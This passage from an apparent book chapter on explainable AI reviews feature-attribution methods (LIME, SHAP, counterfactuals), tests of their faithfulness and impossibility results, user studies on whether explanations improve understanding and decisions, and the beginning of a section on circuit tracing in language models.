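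Someone may also have an interest in leaving users confused. People can manipulate an explanation to hide the feature that decided the output. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a less obvious grey area between honest error and fabrication, where people know a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. A lender that chose its comparison to blame income alone would fall into this area.

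### Three rules

Sullivan proposes three rules for testing whether an explanation distorts only what is irrelevant. Here *b* is the opaque model, *e* is the explanation, *x* is a case, *X* is the set of its features, and *I* is the set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Map | *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every *x* | The explanation gives the same output as the model in every case. |
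| Elimination | *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every *Y* ⊆ *I* | Removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features, alone or together, leaves the model's output unchanged. |
| Prob | *P*(rule(*x*)) > *t* for every *x* | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*. |

LIME and SHAP fail the map rule, and if Rudin is right, any explanation that passed it would make the opaque model unnecessary. Passing would still not be enough, because, as Sullivan points out, people usually want to know the reasons for an output. A second model that produces the same outputs may not supply those reasons, as with the two decision trees that match the multiplying lender.

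The elimination rule deals with reasons more directly, and it applies to one decision at a time. An applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean credit record scores 0 with the multiplying lender, whose score is *x*₁ · *x*₂. Having just one of the two would leave the score at 0, but having both would raise it to 1. Anyone who tests the features one by one will therefore conclude, wrongly, that neither matters. LIME gives a similar result in a narrow neighbourhood. If each changed feature multiplies a case's weight by 0.1, both coefficients are only about 0.09.

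An explanation that lists both features as irrelevant therefore fails the elimination rule, but only if *Y* can be the whole of *I*. Sullivan writes the rule with the symbol ⊂, which some mathematicians take to exclude the whole set. On that reading the explanation would pass, because each feature would be tested only on its own.

Changing all the omitted features together can also miss their influence. The model that flags an application when the stated address differs from the one on the credit file gives the same output if both addresses change to the same new one, but it raises a flag if only one changes. A thorough test therefore has to try every combination of omitted features. If an explanation shows 3 of 20 yes/no features, the 17 it omits form 131,071 combinations, which a computer can test quickly for a small model. A photograph divided into 200 patches has too many combinations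 to test.

The rule also does not specify what removing a feature means. If removing "steady income" means recording a "no", nothing changes for an applicant who already has a "no", and the test passes trivially. To find the problem at the multiplying lender, someone has to change each "no" to a "yes". The elimination rule therefore has the same difficulty with missing features as SHAP.

In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested for elimination, but she concluded that feature attributions probably fail it, because small changes to the input can alter them and people can manipulate them. This indirect evidence shows that an explanation can go wrong, but one would have to run the model to find out whether a particular explanation has left out something that mattered.

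### How much agreement is enough?

The third rule allows for methods that succeed most of the time. Sullivan cites a 2019 study in which Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the outputs of several explanation methods with those of the models being explained. The best method approached 85 per cent agreement, and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan thinks even 80 per cent may be too low for an explanation meant to identify causes, though it could be good enough for a developer looking for bugs.

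An average of this kind does not establish her rule as written, which requires the probability to exceed the threshold for every case. Suppose an explanation agrees with a lender's model on 850 of 1,000 applications, and all 150 errors concern the 200 self-employed applicants. The explanation is then wrong about three-quarters of the self-employed. A bank would find this out by reporting agreement separately for different groups, but not from the 85 per cent alone.

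Agreement in outputs is only one way of measuring faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey list several others and warn that they are not equivalent. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output drops when someone removes the features an explanation ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is how far it drops when someone keeps only those features, which resembles Sullivan's elimination rule with *Y* as the whole of *I*. For a successful applicant to the multiplying lender, the score drops from 1 to 0 whether someone removes income or keeps only income. An explanation that shows only income therefore does as well as possible on comprehensiveness and as badly as possible on sufficiency.

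Some tests favour particular methods. A third measure, for example, checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline. SHAP passes automatically because Lundberg and Lee designed it to have this property, so passing is no evidence that its attributions predict how the output would change if a feature were removed.

Removal tests have problems too. On images, researchers often replace pixels with noise or a plausible filling, in order of the pixels' supposed importance, and measure how quickly the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods is very sensitive to the choice of replacement. When one method beats another, the result may therefore mostly reflect that choice.

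*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to fix this by building the choice into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only relative to a stated family of changes and a stated tolerance. It must predict the effects of those changes, which must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Both common approaches fall short of this standard. Methods that measure the effect of tiny changes fail to predict the effects of the larger ones people care about, and methods that remove features put the model in situations it wasn't trained for. The definition is demanding, but it makes test results much easier to interpret because readers know which changes the explanation should cover.

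### Maps that ignore the network

Researchers can run some tests of an explanation without knowing the correct one. A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of trained networks with maps of networks that had the same structure but random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about dogs, so an explanation of how a trained one recognises a dog should look different. According to Schuster and Boge's *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), the maps were strikingly similar for most of the methods. Researchers cannot learn much about what a trained network has learned from a map that looks nearly the same for an untrained one.

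Schuster and Boge use this result to support one of two requirements for any explanation method. A method should give different explanations for models or cases that differ, which the saliency maps failed to do, and similar explanations for models or cases that are similar. They cite another experiment in which researchers added a constant to the input data. The network's predictions did not change, but several kinds of saliency map highlighted the wrong pixels.

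The second requirement needs care because a correct explanation must sometimes change abruptly. For example, a score might rise with the number of credit cards up to three and then fall. A person with two cards and a person with four would then have similar applications but need opposite advice. Mathematicians have proved that attributions which change smoothly from case to case can give wrong advice near such a turning point. Schuster and Boge allow for this by making the permitted difference between two explanations depend on context, but that also makes the requirement easier to satisfy.

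Both requirements can help identify a bad method, but meeting them doesn't show that a method is good. A method could respond to every change in the network and still misreport what changed.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. For sufficiently flexible models, neither SHAP nor a related method called Integrated Gradients can guarantee better answers than random guessing to some simple "what if" questions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount, along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

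A case with one feature shows why. Three imaginary lenders consider only income, and their applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 20,000 to 40,000. Each lender's score follows a straight line between the values in the table. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score, and the average is 0.5 for all three lenders.

| Lender | Score at 20,000 | Score at 30,000 | Score at 40,000 | SHAP value at 30,000 | Effect of a higher income |
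|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Helps |
| Falling | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Hurts |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |

Someone who earns 30,000 gets an income attribution of zero from every lender and would probably conclude that income is irrelevant to all of them, but it is irrelevant to only one.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such cases can always be constructed. For any applicant, feature and attribution value, and any way the score could respond to small changes in that feature, there is a model with exactly that attribution and that response. They construct it by fixing the model's behaviour near the applicant and adjusting it further away, which changes the average score and therefore the attribution.

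The theorem covers every method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline, and if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature must get the attribution it would have had alone. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some baseline cases lie outside the range in question. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, a condition that ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet.

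Someone might use the attribution alone to decide whether a score is rising or falling. If their procedure is guaranteed to identify a falling score at least 80 per cent of the time, whatever the model, then its guaranteed rate for identifying a rising score can be no more than 20 per cent. They could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and answering "falling" four times out of five.

This result concerns guarantees, so attribution methods may still be useful in some cases. Almost all of them work on linear models. A plain gradient correctly shows whether a feature matters for small enough changes in that feature. A developer who knows more about the network or its training data might also be able to interpret SHAP values correctly. And the models in the proof could be rare in practice, since Bilodeau and colleagues built them to make the methods fail.

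They checked this last possibility with a proof and an experiment. They proved that, for a family of very simple curves that does not meet their assumptions, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples at a time, they moved single features up and down by up to 10 per cent of their range and recorded how the network responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments, both on whether raising a feature would help and on whether the feature mattered at all. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

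The image results may matter less than they seem to, because each feature was a single pixel and few people want to know about one pixel. The tabular data is more like a loan application, and those results count against reading a positive SHAP value as advice to increase that feature.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that the situation is in one way worse. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. But it also proves a positive result for attributions to *groups* of features. The multiplying lender illustrates why this might help. Giving "income and record together" a score of 1 is correct, but any way of splitting that score between the two is arbitrary.

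*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* defends imperfect explanations in science but excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution, citing Bilodeau and colleagues. This exclusion makes the defence more plausible and narrower, because a scientist has to test a method on the task at hand before relying on the defence.

A test from October 2026 fits the same pattern. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. SHAP helped somewhat in finding the features that mattered. The correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the size of its real effect was about 0.26 in one setting and 0.28 in another, where 1 would be perfect. SHAP did not help predict the direction of the effect, for which the correlation in the first setting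 was −0.05. A simpler measure, the weights of a linear classifier, reached 0.41 on direction.

### Asking the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. This matches the first stage of Sullivan's framework, except that a direct test replaces the explanation method.

They can guarantee this works if the model's output never changes faster than some known rate. Suppose moving a feature by one unit can change the output by at most one unit, and we want to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can ever change the output by more than 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never produce a false positive. For ten features changing together, the same confidence takes roughly 20,000 trials, and this number grows exponentially with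 the number of features.

A known limit on how fast a neural network's output can change with its input rules out a large jump in the output between two tests that are close together. Such a limit does part of what the error formula does for the ideal gas law. Many developers do not have a useful one for their model, and without it, repeated testing gives good evidence but no guarantee.

### When methods disagree

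People who use explanation methods at work often try several and get conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They worried when methods differed in which features came out on top, how those features ranked, or whether a feature counted for or against the output.

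Krishna and colleagues developed six measures from these worries. Suppose one explanation of a refusal lists income, debt and age, in that order, and another lists debt, income and postcode. The explanations share two of their three top features, so *feature agreement* is two-thirds. No feature has the same position in both lists, so *rank agreement* is zero. If both explanations count income and debt against the applicant, *sign agreement* is two-thirds, and a stricter measure that requires the same sign and position gives zero. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user selects.

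They applied these measures to six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset recorded seven features for each of 4,937 American defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on loan applications, which had 20 features. They disagreed even more on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

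The figures depend heavily on what counts as a feature. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP shared 95 per cent of their top features, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The number of features also matters, because any two lists of five features out of seven must have at least three in common. Feature agreement on the defendants therefore could not have fallen below 60 per cent, even if the methods had chosen at random.

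When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of their answers the data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or admitted to having no rule. A company can therefore often choose among several explanations, and apparently few of its experts would have a principled reason for the choice. The disagreement does not prove that any particular explanation is wrong.

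### Using several methods together

Sullivan suggests that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals might work better together. This would be multiple-model idealization, as when chemists use two incompatible accounts of how atoms bond. The test for each method could then be less demanding, since each would only have to get one aspect of the model right.

One difficulty she sees is that there is no rule for combining the methods when they conflict. Another is that several explanations at once can confuse people, so she doubts that the approach would work outside teams of engineers checking a model.

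Another idea is to trust whatever the methods agree on. Schuster and Boge quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that the truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same answer, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

LIME and SHAP are not very independent, however, because both assume that feature effects add up. For the multiplying lender, SHAP and the equal-weight version of LIME agree on all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures, yet both would mislead a successful applicant about the effect of losing one feature. The very narrow LIME fit gets this effect right but would look like the outlier.

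Schuster and Boge anticipate this sort of problem and hold that agreement between methods counts for little unless each method has first met their two requirements by itself. Here, the requirement that different models get different explanations exposes the error, because both methods give the same numbers for the lender that averages the two answers as for the other lender. But somebody has to think of comparing those two lenders, which is easy with two short formulas and much harder with a neural network.

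Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training a model that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree about it. This might produce a simpler model that is easier to explain correctly, or it might only remove a warning that the explanations may be wrong. Developers cannot tell which has happened from the agreement alone.

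Schuster and Boge defend their reliance on consistency by saying that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. This is fair for questions such as how much of the model's output to attribute to income, but it is too pessimistic about what the model would do with a different income, which a developer can find out by running it.

Fleisher's comparison with science suggests that the methods pick out different patterns in the same model. If so, some disagreements may not need resolving. In his 2023 talk *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, announced by the Central New York Humanities Corridor, he claimed only that this approach could "partially alleviate" the problem. The conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that the right idealization depends on both the model and the audience, and that this should help determine which method to use.

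The score that depends on credit cards shows how this can happen even when one method counts a feature in the applicant's favour and the other counts it against them. Suppose the lender's scores for zero to five cards are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and each number of cards is equally common among applicants. The average score is about 0.52. An applicant with four cards scores 0.8, so SHAP gives the cards a positive value of about 0.28. A method that measures the effect of adding one card gives a negative value, because the score would fall to 0.5. Both values are correct, since SHAP compares the applicant's score with the average across applicants, while the other method compares it with the score the same applicant would have with one more card.

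This defence works only if each explanation comes with the question it answers. Otherwise anyone whose method gives a strange result can say that the method has found a different pattern. A bar chart labelled "credit cards: +0.28" does not show the applicant that the comparison is with other applicants, and someone who takes it as a reason to get a fifth card will lose 0.3 points.

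## Do people who see explanations understand better?

An applicant who sees "credit cards: +0.28" might apply for a fifth card or might see that doing so would be a mistake. Researchers can test whether people understand a model by showing them explanations of it and then asking what it would do with a different application. In such experiments, some people learn to predict the model or find a flaw in it, while many others mistakenly feel that they understand it. When people make decisions with an AI's help, adding explanations to its predictions has improved the decisions very little on average.

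### Understanding as something people can do

On Ylikoski's behavioural criterion, people show that they understand by what they can do, such as answering "what if" questions. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, sort the relevant abilities into six groups. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants:

| Ability | What a person can do |
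|---|---|
| Recognizing | See that "10" means tenth place in the ranking |
| Assessing | Notice when a ranking is unreasonable or unfair |
| Predicting | Say roughly where a new applicant will rank |
| Intervening | Change an application, or the system, to get a chosen result |
| Explaining | Say what produced a ranking |
| Designing | Specify the parts of such a system and how they work together |

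The later abilities are usually harder, but people need not acquire them in order. Someone might be able to explain how a ranking came about without knowing enough about the job to judge whether the ranking was reasonable. Different people also need different abilities. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to assess what led to the rejection, while a developer who wants to make the system fairer has to intervene.

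Many experimenters test whether people can predict a model's outputs. A good score is limited evidence of understanding because, as Speith and colleagues accept, a person can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs. Asking people to spot the model's errors instead tests whether they can assess it.

Understanding a model is also different from relying on it appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Neither guarantees better decisions. Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 lung scans correctly and a doctor working alone reads 80 correctly. The doctor could get 90 right by always following the model, without understanding it or catching any of its ten errors. Another doctor might understand the model very well but know too little about lungs to correct it.

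*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 24 studies that measured people's understanding of a model's behaviour, 23 that measured how well they did their task, and only two that measured reliance. The review defines reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine. That definition leaves out whether handing over control was a good idea.

Reliance is also hard to measure, because a person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer without it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) therefore counts how often people switch to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Switching is appropriate only when the AI is right, so researchers have to look at its correct and incorrect advice separately.

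### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them, but their answers are unreliable. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, explain in detail how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

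Chromik and colleagues (2021) found a similar illusion with explanations of AI. They showed people without technical training a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values for single outputs, and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. A supervised study had 40 participants and an online one had 107. Participants' confidence in their understanding fell once the researchers tested it.

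Explanations written by language models can have the same effect. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. The participants then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent (guessing would give about 50).

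The participants' notes suggest why explanations helped some of them and not others. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also answered the second question, but it could mislead when it included a vivid but irrelevant detail. For example, one of GPT-4's explanations compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth count this among the cases where a persuasive explanation distracted people from the right prediction.

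The gain may be small partly because people can't use what the explanations contain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other language models could better predict a model's behavior after reading its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

People can even gain confidence from explanations they know they cannot follow. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes an experiment in which people watched three robots cross a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons in plain language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible action was, but they did not show why one action was better than another.

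People without a background in AI found the numbers hard to understand and took that as a sign of intelligence. People with an AI background found the robot that gave them the least understandable, but still thought it more intelligent and expected to be able to use the numbers later. The researchers had included the numbers only as a baseline and had not expected anyone to trust them. Technical training therefore changed people's reasons for the illusion but did not prevent it.

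### Predicting the model

Experiments with real software can rarely show how much an explanation's accuracy matters, because nobody knows exactly how accurate the explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating both the AI and its explanations. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

The 200 participants saw wavy lines on a chart and predicted whether the AI would label each one A or B. Every A line contained a particular peak and every B line a particular valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size. Coloured highlighting, like that of a feature attribution, marked the part of the line that had supposedly decided the label. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

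Baer and colleagues divided the participants into four groups and varied how much of the highlighting fell on the part that mattered. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

| Highlighting in the right place | Average correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

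Explanations that were 70 per cent correct were almost useless. The difference between the top two groups was too uncertain to show whether small errors do harm.

These results don't count against every kind of simplification. Shifting the highlighting gives the wrong part of the line as the reason for the label, and on Strevens's account an idealization must get that right. An explanation that accurately marked only the peak might have worked as well as a complete one.

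Many people failed even when the highlighting was entirely correct, which is a more serious problem for defenders of explanations. In that group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly, while many of the rest did little better than guessing. Fleisher's account requires that people can use the information in an explanation, and a correct explanation evidently does not ensure that they can. When asked what the AI had used, 23 people across all four groups described only the coloured highlighting and did not mention the line underneath.

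Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct highlighting, only 12 named the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, because bumps on a chart are hard to describe. Others may have learned to use the highlighting without forming a correct idea of how the AI worked, which in Speith and colleagues' terms means they could predict but not explain.

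Most of this would not have been visible in the participants' own ratings. In the group with fully correct highlighting, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 and 37 per cent in the two groups that performed close to chance. Ratings were somewhat related to actual performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and someone trying to judge whether an explanation is good cannot assume that it is.

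In preregistered experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who saw a model that used only two features, along with the weight it gave each one, predicted its output better than those who saw a larger or hidden model. But they were no better at following the model when following it would have helped. Participants who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

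These weights were the model's own, so the explanation was completely faithful. Rudin objects that post hoc explanations may misrepresent what a model does, but that cannot explain why people missed the mistakes here. An interpretable model avoids that problem, but its users still need to pay attention to notice its mistakes.

The wording of an explanation can affect how well people understand it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Martens and colleagues, who had a language model turn SHAP values into short stories. Readers of the stories did much better on questions about the AI model's reasoning than readers of the raw values, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions.

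### Finding a flaw

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the simulated AI always followed the correct rule. An explanation may be more valuable when a model has learned a wrong rule, as with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created this flaw by training the classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.

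They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

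This is good evidence that explanations can expose a flaw to people able to recognise it, but it shows less clearly how much LIME contributed. The same students answered both times, no comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations, and nearly half the students had thought of the snow without any help.

Ribeiro and colleagues also had some success with people who had no training in machine learning. They used a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly by using authors' names and other details that would be useless elsewhere. It correctly classified 94.0 per cent of the posts held back for testing, but only 57.3 per cent of a new set of religious and atheist websites. A version trained on cleaner data correctly classified 88.6 per cent of the posts and 69.0 per cent of the websites.

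The worse classifier had the higher score on the usual test, but most of the online workers who saw explanations of both classifiers picked the better one. Other workers read explanations of the worse classifier and struck out words that seemed irrelevant, taking less than four minutes a round. Retraining the classifier without those words made it more accurate on the websites. The workers didn't need to know how the classifier worked, because anyone can see that an author's name is a poor guide to what a website is about.

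Explanations of a flawed model helped clinicians much less in an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 American states written descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and saw an AI's predictions for some patients. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

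On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. Jabbour and colleagues also tested biased models that made systematic mistakes about certain patients. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) likewise reports that explanations did not reduce the harm.

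The clinicians could have found the bias in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, much like highlighting the snow behind a wolf. Seeing these features highlighted did not help the clinicians recover from the bias.

One likely reason is that the two groups had different tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues asked their students whether they trusted the classifier and how it worked, so the students were looking for a flaw. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and the model was just one of several sources of information. The students had also studied machine learning and knew that a classifier can pick up a misleading pattern. The experiments differ in too many other ways for us to tell which of these differences mattered,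 but a hospital's use of AI looks far more like the experiment with clinicians.

### Following the model when it is wrong

Explanations can make people follow an AI more often, whether or not it is right. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people do three kinds of task with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, including when it was wrong.

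Marusich and colleagues found much the same with a language model. In a preregistered experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the task and its instructions. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

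The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and the increase came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it is less reliable than the other results.

If explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, reliance could rise without any change in accuracy. Suppose an AI is right about 70 of 100 students and wrong about 30. If an explanation persuades someone to accept three more of the right predictions and three more of the wrong ones, that person follows the AI six more times but gets the same number of answers right. Researchers who measured only reliance might report that the explanation had won people's trust.

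The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and people took longer to answer after reading them. Marusich and colleagues suspect that participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. A moderate tone may therefore mislead people more, at least if they have learned to distrust advertising.

Explanations can sometimes reduce over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews several experiments in which explanations or links to evidence had this effect, although few people opened the links and inspected the evidence. People have also been better at identifying unreliable advice when they were told how uncertain the AI was. They can use this information to decide when to check an answer, while reading a list of reasons for the answer may persuade them that they don't need to.

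### Deciding better

The most comprehensive evidence on decisions is Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combines 33 studies from 27 articles. People given an AI's predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the predictions alone, so most of the benefit came from the predictions. If participants' scores typically differ from the average by 12 percentage points, the two gains are about six points and one point.

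Even the one point may be an overestimate. The 17 studies with a low risk of bias showed a gain of 0.05 over predictions alone, which is compatible with no effect, while the four with a high risk showed 0.28. Haag also mentions an earlier analysis of nine articles, which found a similarly small gain that could have been due to chance. The newer comparison had more than 7,700 participants, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the small average.

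Haag found that results varied between studies, so the average may conceal large benefits in particular settings. The kind of explanation did not account for this variation. Feature attributions gave a gain of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that the benefit depends on whether an explanation suits the task.

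This plausibly explains the poor result for counterfactuals. Someone deciding whether a borrower will repay gains little from hearing what the model would have predicted for a different borrower, though a refused applicant might gain a great deal. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in another setting, in which 118 non-experts scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactual images than with LIME or a third method.

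The same review describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw saliency maps. Even for these experts, the maps evidently gave no large advantage. The 0.8-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and practice could have contributed to it, since the maps always came last.

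Explanations of images may matter less than the quality of the AI. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect. People's habits of thought may also matter less than expected. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025) reports that people who enjoy effortful thinking decided no more accurately with explanations than people who don't.

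### Who took part, and in what

Many of these participants were members of the public doing a short task online. Marusich and colleagues paid theirs 5 dollars for about 20 minutes, and nobody's education depended on the answers. People with more at stake might read explanations more carefully, but the clinicians' results give little reason to expect this. The clinicians also judged written cases rather than patients in person. A single session cannot show what a doctor would learn about a model's weaknesses by using it every day for a year.

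The clinical review that covers the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated how understandable and trustworthy they found a kind of saliency map. High ratings in such a survey could reflect anything from a real grasp of the model to the illusion of understanding that Chromik and colleagues found.

Haag's analysis also provides little evidence about understanding, because it was about decisions. It excluded 15 articles because their participants had to predict the model's output instead of the right answer. This made the remaining studies easier to compare, but it removed the task that Baer and colleagues used to measure understanding. Some people could therefore have learned a good deal about the model but had no use for that knowledge in their decisions, which would be consistent with a near-zero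 effect.

The difference matters most to someone like the loan applicant, who does not use the model to make decisions. The applicant needs to predict what the model would do with a different application and to find a change that would reverse the refusal.

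## Do internal analysis and a model's own stated reasons do better?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all depend on rerunning a model with altered inputs, and they show little of what happens inside it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out which internal parts of a network produce an output, and how. Asking a language model for its reasons takes much less work. Both approaches can reveal things that the usual methods miss, but they also misdescribe the network. Researchers who study its internal parts can at least record some of the errors.

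### Building a readable substitute

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method of this kind in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method traces a language model's computation from a prompt to the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model passes the text through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons processes it. Studying individual neurons rarely helps, because a typical neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

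Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the neurons. It has far more units than there are neurons, and many of these units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or sport in general. These internal features are different from input features such as an applicant's income. They train the substitute to reproduce the output of each block of neurons while keeping as few features active as possible. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

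For a small 18-layer research model, the best version of the substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, but the agreement is still too low for the substitute to explain much by itself.

To explain the output for one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute. They add a fixed error term, *e* = *y* − *ŷ*, where *y* is what a block of neurons produces on that prompt and *ŷ* is the substitute's version. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the substitute works in the same way.

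With these parts fixed, the direct effects of the features on one another add up. A feature with activity *a* and a connection of weight *w* to a later feature contributes *a* · *w* to it. LIME and SHAP also assume that effects add up, but the researchers made this true of the substitute by freezing the parts that would otherwise make it false. They can then draw a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output, with an arrow for each contribution. The error terms appear as points with arrows going out and none coming in.

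Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the features with little influence on the output. They then score how much of the influence in the graph still comes from parts a person can inspect, counting both the error terms and everything they removed as unexplained. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the scores were:

| Points kept in the graph | Completeness score (1 = nothing unexplained) |
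|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
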